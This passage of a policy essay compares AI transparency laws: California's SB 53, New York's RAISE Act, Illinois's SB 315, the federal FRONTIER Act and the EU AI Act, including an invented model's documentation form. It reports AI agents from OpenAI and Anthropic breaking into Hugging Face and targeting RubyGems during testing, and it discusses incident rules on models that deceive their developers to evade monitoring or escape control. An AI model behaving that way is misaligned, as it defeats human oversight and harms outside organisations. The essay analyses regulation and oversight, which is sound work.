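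The weakness of this arrangement is the time between building a model internally and deploying it, when a rival can't see it. Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. A company that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of work at full speed before its rival can react. The effect of that delay depends on the danger:

- If the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits from racing, pacing fails however short the delay.
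- If the risk is intermediate, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough.
- If the risk is high, pacing can last whatever the delay, because each company would rather hold back than risk the disaster.

In the intermediate case, companies can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond afterwards. They also conceded in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

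Transparency still doesn't guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that both companies may still race, however long the delay. In their earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies can stop for good but learn of each other's decision late. If news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster news usually helps. But when each company is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster news can tempt it to wait for the other to stop first, so an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once no longer holds.

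Both models include only two companies, each of which eventually gets accurate information about the other. In practice, several developers compete near the frontier, and their disclosures are patchier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes a fixed pace of safety research, so its model can't show whether publishing safety methods might speed up everyone's safety work.

In the models, disclosing only to regulators has a drawback. California's confidential summaries can't reassure competitors, though they also can't set off a race between companies that discover they are close. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using an embedded evaluator such as METR to track internal progress. An evaluator could in principle confirm, without publishing a company's test scores, that the company was keeping to an agreed pace.

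### Enough to verify, but not enough to expose

Countries that negotiate over weapons have long struggled to prove restraint without giving away secrets. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be good enough to catch cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or build up its own arms. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than is safe to allow, no agreement is possible.

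A simplified version of their calculation shows where the lower limit comes from. Suppose a country that secretly builds a weapon has a 10% chance of finishing it in each period. Finishing it is worth 50 points more than being caught, and each attempt subtracts 1 point, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 points, which the country loses if inspectors detect the attempt or if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious. If inspectors detect an unfinished attempt with probability *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*t*). The loss equals the gain when *t* is one third, so cheating brings no net gain from that point on. If inspections that thorough would also show the other side where to strike, the agreement fails.

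Coe and Vaynman used this trade-off to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors before the 2003 war even though it had no weapons of mass destruction. Its government feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections.

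The trade-off is worst when the restricted activity is small, easy to mistake for civilian work, or located alongside other secrets. The last two conditions apply to AI development. A training run can look much like ordinary commercial computing, and the computers an inspector would need to examine may also hold the model's weights and the company's research. To check whether a developer protects its weights well, an inspector must learn how it protects them, which is what a thief would want to know. Data centers are the closest equivalent to warships because they are large and hard to hide, but counting them doesn't show what they are used for.

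Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never produces a false alarm about a country that is complying. Forbidden and permitted AI work may look alike, so false alarms could be common, which would make agreements harder to keep than their model implies.

Domestic law has an advantage over arms control because the inspector doesn't have to be a competitor. A regulator or auditor can examine a company's secrets without gaining a commercial edge from them, and a court can punish the company for lying. The remaining danger is that someone could steal the secrets from the inspector, an objection trade groups raised against SB 53. The United States and China have no authority above them to act as inspector, so each would have to decide how much of its AI work to let its main rival see.

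## The legal texts: American laws on frontier AI

Three American states regulate frontier AI. Each requires developers to write about their own risks, publish some of what they write and send the rest to the state in confidence. None sends its own inspectors into the companies. California's SB 53 came first. New York and Illinois built their laws on the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so most of what this section says about the California law applies to all three.

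### Who has to disclose in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers a company once it starts training a model above the 10^26 threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

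Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, defined narrowly as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, which are much the same as in the July 2025 draft: give expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evade control. A fraud scheme that robs a million people in separate incidents doesn't qualify, nor does a fall in share prices of any size.

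The definition also excludes information that a model provides if people can find it elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". Regulating a chatbot for repeating an encyclopedia would achieve little. But Bostrom's attention hazards can consist entirely of public facts, and a model may add considerable danger by turning a hundred scattered papers into one clear set of instructions. A developer and the state could reasonably disagree about whether those instructions are substantially similar to the papers.

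Smaller frontier developers have lighter disclosure duties under SB 53 and face no fine for neglecting them, even if they fail to report an incident. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, which the law defines by revenue. The California Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but revenue is a poor measure of how advanced a company's models are. A start-up with billions from investors and almost no sales could train one of the strongest models in the world and face no fine under SB 53 for hiding an incident. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update how the law defines these developers.

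### Companies write their own rules

A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights and the response to safety incidents. The framework must also cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

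SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these, so a company could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that no model would ever reach it. The law does not let officials reject such a framework.

The law binds the company to its framework, but only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit would probably worry most developers more than the penalty.

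A developer can also rewrite a promise that has become inconvenient. It must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. It could relax a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and explain the change three weeks later. The text leaves unclear which version binds the company in the meantime. Even so, the rule guarantees journalists and employees two dated versions to compare and a stated reason to test, which voluntary policies did not.

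SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This clause may matter more than the framework. On a plain reading, it covers a chief executive's interview or a company blog post. Large developers must also be truthful about their compliance with their frameworks. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. Grossman's argument that a seller's silence reveals bad news works only if sellers can't lie, and this clause helps create that condition for claims about AI safety.

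### Reports on new models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which shows whether the model is dangerous.

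Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and describe the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty. Developers that already published good system cards could therefore continue much as before, and the law's main effect on them is to make this disclosure mandatory.

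Each large developer decides for itself when a modification is substantial, and must explain in its framework how it decides. Companies update their models often, so a broad definition of a minor update could spare them many reports. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release, which is sensible, since a developer would otherwise have to publish its results before the evaluators had finished. A model that a company uses only internally never triggers a public report.

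### What only the state receives

Developers send the confidential summaries of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. The summaries must cover "any assessment" of that risk, but this clause only requires a company to summarize assessments it has made. Whether it must make any depends on what its own framework promises. An unalarming summary could therefore come from a careful company with little to report or from one that has hardly looked, which leaves the regulator with the problem Dye described.

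All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The law lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

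The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The state can receive a warning before anyone is harmed only under the deception clause, which applies only when a model uses deception against its own developer's controls.

The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the 24-hour deadline starts when it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The standard report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel, but the office doesn't have to review their reports.

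SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them with a public-records request. The law's stated reason is that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. It must limit access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. This partly addresses trade groups' fear that hackers would steal the reports from the state, but protecting them also depends on the office's computer security.

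The office's annual incident summaries, which begin on January 1, 2027, must be anonymous and "aggregated". The definition of an incident is strict and few companies train frontier models, so the first summaries may be nearly empty. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, it's unclear what an aggregated summary would contain.

### What companies may cut

SB 53 lets a developer redact a published document when necessary to protect its "trade secrets", its "cybersecurity", "public safety" or "the national security of the United States", or to comply with another federal or state law that requires it to withhold the information. A developer may not redact information only because it is embarrassing.

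The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version. If it removes the name of a pathogen from a test result, it might note that it has withheld the name of a biological agent for public safety. The reader then knows that the test took place and roughly what is missing. Sometimes an exact description would reveal the withheld information, so the law requires only as much description as the reason for the redaction permits.

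The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator or a court could then compare it with the published version, so a company that has hidden a bad result by calling it a trade secret risks being caught for as long as the original exists. But the developer doesn't have to send the original to anyone, and SB 53 doesn't assign any official to check redactions.

Companies can also withhold information more easily by leaving it out of a summary than by redacting it. The law requires *summaries* of risk assessments, and a summary leaves things out by nature. A company that writes "we tested the model for biological risks and found them acceptable" has redacted nothing, so it has no redactions to describe or justify. The redaction rules work best on companies that start from a detailed document, and those companies need the rules least. A rule on how much detail a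 summary must contain would do more to prevent such omissions than stricter rules on redaction.

### Nobody has to check

The lack of verification is the most serious weakness in SB 53. Its fines for false statements and broken promises deter a company only if someone can detect the violations, and the people best placed to detect them are the company's employees. The law protects some of these employees when they report violations. Otherwise, the Office of Emergency Services has to rely on what developers tell it. Legislators knew of the problem, since they removed a requirement for annual outside audits before passing the bill.

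The case for a narrow law is that it was easy for companies to obey and hard for the state to get wrong. The California Legislature observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. Making this practice compulsory adds little work for a company that already follows it. It also doesn't require the state to choose a safety standard before experts agree on one, or to hold many secrets that someone could steal.

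New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, raised a similar concern when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These concerns are good reasons for a legislature to avoid prescribing safeguards, but weaker reasons not to check whether a company has kept the promises it chose to make.

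### New York and Illinois

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She signed the original on December 19, 2025, and the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York's law close to California's. It replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but the final law has neither, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* noted.

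Illinois added audits back with SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which described it as the first state law to require independent audits of this kind. The table compares California's statute with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text (the version one chamber passed to the other) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

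| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework duty from 2028 |
| The framework must describe | how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | how it "approaches" the same ten |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
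| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one occurred |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the state agrees | Every three months, or as the state agrees |
| First anonymized state report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
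| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

All three states have the same redaction grounds, five-year rule and 24-hour deadline for emergencies. They also define a critical safety incident the same way, so New York's faster reports cover the same rare events. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests and fine only large developers for failing to file them.

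New York and Illinois set a shorter deadline than California, 72 hours, but the more important difference is when it starts. In California, a company might argue that it hasn't "discovered" an incident until its engineers finish investigating. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a slow internal inquiry doesn't delay the deadline.

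The phrase "in detail" could also matter a good deal, because it gives New York's attorney general a basis for arguing that a vague framework breaks the law. That would be hard to argue in California. A developer is unlikely to write one framework for New York and a vaguer one for California, so readers everywhere may benefit from the stricter wording. The new office can also make rules that require further reporting or publication, including of information after an incident, which lets officials fix some of the law's gaps without another vote in the legislature.

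New York and Illinois also require large developers to register with the state and identify their major owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of 5% or more. Of the three states, only Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Researchers could then compare many reports by computer, although a common format won't help much if companies run different tests.

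### Washington's plans for the state laws

The federal government first acted against state AI regulation in general. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order created no disclosure duty. It also didn't cancel any state law, because an agency that challenges a statute still has to win in court.

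Congress has a much stronger power, preemption, which lets it override state laws with a federal one. The White House has urged Congress to use it. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported the administration's position that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The interstate argument is fair, since a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, but it is a better argument for a federal rule than for no rule at all.

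In early June 2026, Roll Call reported that Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The agencies may learn a good deal about a model before its release. But a developer can decline, and a voluntary review does not give the public a right to the results or replace a state's reporting rules.

A few days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent verification among the draft's rules for frontier models. In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year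 preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could apply to all three state frontier laws.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, DLA Piper noted. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised against passing it as written. The institute recommended overriding fewer state laws and giving the federal government somewhat stronger powers.

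### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a bill devoted to frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. On most points, the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make developers disclose more than California does:

- *Who is large.* A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. That would catch a rich start-up with modest sales.
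- *Published results.* Every frontier developer, large or not, would have to publish information about its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Large ones would also publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements and a redacted audit report.
- *Incidents.* Theft of model weights or loss of control would be reportable within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.
- *Redactions.* A developer that redacts a publication would have to send the original to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
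- *Penalties.* Fines of up to $1 million would accumulate for each day a violation continued, and would apply to smaller frontier developers too.

The bill is weaker than SB 53 in two places. It adds a provision letting developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". A company could use this to withhold an account of its safeguards, which is much of what outsiders need to judge the company. The bill also bans only *knowingly* false statements in a transparency report, so the ban would not cover a misleading interview.

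Unlike the state laws, the bill would also let the secretary of commerce act on what developers disclose. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could suspend or restrict a model, even one the company uses only internally, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. Licensed verification organizations would assess the very largest developers and refer imminent dangers to the secretary within 72 hours, so an alarming report could lead to a decision within days.

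In exchange, states would lose their separate rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarized the preemption clause as a ban on "new substantive obligations" from the states on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, which suggests that it would cover existing laws despite the word "new". State attorneys general could still opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers under the federal law.

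Supporters see this as a fair trade. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, one backer praised "a single, clear national standard", and Representative Scott Franklin emphasized that the bill would regulate only a "handful of companies". Based on the text alone, the public would probably learn more under the FRONTIER Act than under the three state laws. But the framework duty would begin a year after enactment, so if the state laws lapsed when the president signed the bill, developers would have no binding framework for a year. States would also be unable to tighten the rules if federal officials enforced them weakly.

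Congress could avoid duplicate paperwork without overriding the states, because all three state laws already allow for a federal standard. California and New York can let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict. Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole law if the federal rules also require comparable outside audits. If Congress or an agency later weakened the federal rules, California and New York would have to withdraw their approval and apply their own rules again.

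## The legal texts: documentation duties in the EU AI Act

The three American state laws require developers to publish documents about catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act requires them to document much more, but little of it becomes public. Most of it is for business customers and for officials, who receive their part only if they ask for it.

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that puts such a model on the EU market. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises compliance with both articles.

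### Officials, customers and the public

Article 53 requires a different document for each audience. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep a technical file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
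- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The provider also needs a policy for complying with copyright law.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documentation. Annex XI covers the technical file, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters (weights), training data, compute and energy use. The duty varies with the model's "size and risk profile" (*Annex XI*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text). *Annex XII* covers the information that goes to companies that build on the model. It repeats much of the first list and adds practical matters, such as how the model works with other hardware and software.

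The training summary is the only one of these documents that is public. Providers fill in a template that describes the types of sources they used, such as web pages, licensed archives and user data. They also name the websites they copied most from, up to a tenth of all the sites they copied. The summary can help a newspaper decide whether to complain about copyright, but it contains almost no information about catastrophic risk.

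### One invented model and its form

The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants contributed to the Code before the Commission received the final version in July 2025. The Code's Transparency chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, on which each field has boxes showing who may see the answer.

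Suppose a company in Lyon has trained a language model called Alder. The company sells access online but doesn't release the weights. The table covers the form and includes the company's answers about Alder where they help.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of company and model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof that the model is genuine (its official web address) | Yes | Yes | No |
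| Release dates, worldwide and in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier models that Alder modifies (none) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design specifications and assumptions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types of input and output (text and images in, text out) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of parameters | 320 billion | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
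| Distribution in the EU and level of access (online only, no weights) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ways for builders to get access | No | No | Yes |
| License | Link or copy | Link or copy | Type of license |
| Other assets on offer, such as data or code (none) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of AI system that Alder suits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
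| Means of integration, required hardware and software | No | No | Yes |
| Training process, and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the company obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data, in tokens (word fragments) | 18 trillion | 20 trillion | No |
| Scope and main characteristics of the data | Yes | Yes | No |
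| How the company filtered and processed data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for illegal or unsuitable data, and for bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | 100 days; 1 million chip-days | 3–6 months | No |
| Training compute | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| Energy used in training (31,000 megawatt-hours) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Compute needed to run a sample task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Methods of measuring compute and energy | Yes | Yes | No |

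Builders get the information they need to connect Alder to a product, but not the account of how the company trained the model. National authorities get most of the descriptions that the AI Office gets, but with rounder numbers. The rounding protects secrets, because anyone with the more precise figures could divide the chip-days by the days and work out that the company used about 10,000 chips.

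A start-up that builds a chatbot on Alder may see its part of the form before any official sees theirs, because providers must make the builders' fields available without waiting for a request, while the AI Office has to ask. National authorities have to send their requests through the AI Office. Each request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only items "strictly necessary" for the officials' work at the time. Officials therefore need some idea of what is wrong before they can ask about it.

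The form has no column for the public, and the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the form's contents. Article 53 requires evaluation results in the technical file, but the form has no field for safety test results, so Alder's form could look the same whether or not its model would help someone make a pathogen.

### What systemic risk adds

Alder's training compute puts it above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that follow, which include assessing and reducing risk and reporting incidents. The company must also test the model, partly by attacking it, and protect it against theft.

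The relevant risks under the AI Act are broader than in California, where the law covers only disasters above a certain size. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A company that follows the Code's Safety and Security chapter writes a framework describing how it will manage these risks, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, it writes a model report with its risk assessment, safeguards and reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The report is close to the safety case that Kokotajlo and Ball wanted developers to publish, except that it goes to the AI Office.

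Serious incidents have their own deadlines under the Code, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that doesn't yet know everything reports what it knows and records what is missing. The report should also cover related patterns, such as near misses. The five-day rule fills a gap in SB 53, which requires a company to report stolen weights only if somebody gets hurt.

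Very little of this has to become public. The Act does not require a company to publish its risk assessment. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of the framework and model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. The Commission publishes a list of systemic-risk models, but must protect trade secrets when it does.

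Europeans can read what the largest developers publish under California's law, so each system partly covers the other's gaps. But Alder used only about a third of the compute set by California's threshold, so its maker could comply with every law in force and still publish little about the model's dangers.

### Confidentiality and its limits

Article 78 governs what officials may do with the documents they receive. Everyone who helps apply the Act, including outside advisers, must protect trade secrets, source code, public security and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Members of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who assist the AI Office, have signed declarations of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

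Article 78 preserves officials' power to exchange information and issue warnings. If Alder's model report revealed an urgent danger, the AI Office could alert hospitals or power companies without releasing the report. Officials might not act quickly, though, because they would have to decide how much they could disclose without exposing a trade secret. Journalists can request documents under the EU's general access law, but it has exceptions for commercial interests and investigations.

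This arrangement addresses much of the security objection to disclosure, but it also makes the public depend on officials it cannot check. If the AI Office received an alarming report and did nothing, outsiders might never find out.

### Exemptions, signatories and dates

If the company in Lyon released a smaller model under a free and open license and published its weights and details of its architecture and use, it would not have to keep the technical file or prepare information for builders. It would still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption is reasonable up to a point, since outsiders can test a model they have downloaded, but they can't learn from the weights how the company chose its data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

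Following the Code is optional, but obeying the Act is not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. A company that stays out must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying, and so gives up a ready-made method without escaping the duty. (The more than 180 signatories that the Commission announced in August 2026 had signed a different code, on labeling AI-generated content.)

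The rules take effect in stages:

- *August 2, 2025.* The duties began for new models.
- *August 2, 2026.* The Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- *August 2, 2027.* Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

Developers replace their models so often that few of the older ones will still matter by 2027.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, did not change the documentation duties. The Commission's online text marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and none are in Article 53. The Commission had proposed the omnibus partly to delay the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but enforcement for general-purpose models began on the original date.

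### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. An alarming document can therefore lead to action against the model, which is not the case under SB 53. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that would be $1.5 billion, far above SB 53's maximum per violation.

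A week later, on August 10, a regulation took effect that sets out how companies must give the Commission access to their models and how they may defend themselves before it fines them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the text.

The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. The Next Web reported in July that the responsible unit had 36 people, and Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, gave a similar figure for staff working on safety. These staff have to read the documents of every major developer in the world.

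The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said officials wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many had published only a sketchy training summary, or none. The duty to publish one had applied for a year by then, so even the simplest public disclosure requirement in the Act had not worked without enforcement.

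A company that ignores a request will receive another, and can face a fine if it ignores that too.

Incident reporting has produced mixed results. OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which California officials had considered too minor for SB 53. Here the European rule brought a regulator information that the Californian one did not. But OpenAI filed no formal report when its agents targeted the software registry RubyGems, and independent researchers revealed the episode. OpenAI said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggested that the company was interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

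The law makes underreporting easy because it doesn't state clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argued that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents might not be. DLA Piper (2025) noted similar complaints from industry about the definition of a serious incident for high-risk systems. The vague threshold also harms careful companies, because they can't tell whether they are reporting too much.

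By mid-October the AI Office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but officials judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions included whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape, and whether the break-ins had affected any organization based in the EU.

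Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a test

The Act may not cover the break-ins because they happened during testing, and it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission can't punish a company for what happened in its own laboratory. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

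The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach real companies, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which an accidental escape does not closely resemble. The Commission has a better argument if a company was testing a model it already sold, since the exemption covers only the period before release.

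The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for models used purely for a company's own processes, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argued that a model can fall under the Act without a public release. This helps the Commission only if it can show that the company was using the model and not just testing it.

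The Commission may have a stronger case concerning the companies' released models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe and must assess whether those models could escape control. An escape in the laboratory is relevant evidence, and an assessment that ignored it would be hard to defend. On that view, the Commission could penalize a company for a poor assessment without deciding whether the law covers the test itself.

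If the lawyers who favor a broad exemption are right, the Act has a serious gap. Developers know least about a model's behavior when they first test it, and in 2026 agents broke into other companies' systems during such early tests. The American state laws at least require developers to summarize their assessments of the risks from internal use.

### Too heavy or too closed

European companies such as Airbus and Mercedes-Benz warned that the Act's demands could make Europe less competitive in advanced AI, according to The Decision Magazine's *Europe's AI Act hits its first enforcement phase*. This warning seems exaggerated when applied to the Model Documentation Form. The form's recommended word counts total about 3,000, far less than the length of a typical system card. Developers should already have most of the figures in their records, and open-source developers below the systemic-risk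 threshold don't need the form.

The complaint is stronger against the systemic-risk duties. A company may have to write a framework, a report for each model and several incident reports, then defend them all to officials while sending similar documents to three American states. Large developers can afford this. For the company in Lyon, it could take engineers away from safety work, though Latham & Watkins' *GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code of Practice* noted that the Code is meant to allow for smaller firms.

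Critics on the other side object that the public gets too little information. A coalition of European authors, publishers and other rights holders called the Code and the training-summary template a missed opportunity to protect their work. People concerned about catastrophe have more reason to complain, since rights holders at least get a document. Unlike SB 53, the Act does not guarantee the public a dated safety promise to compare with the company's later conduct.

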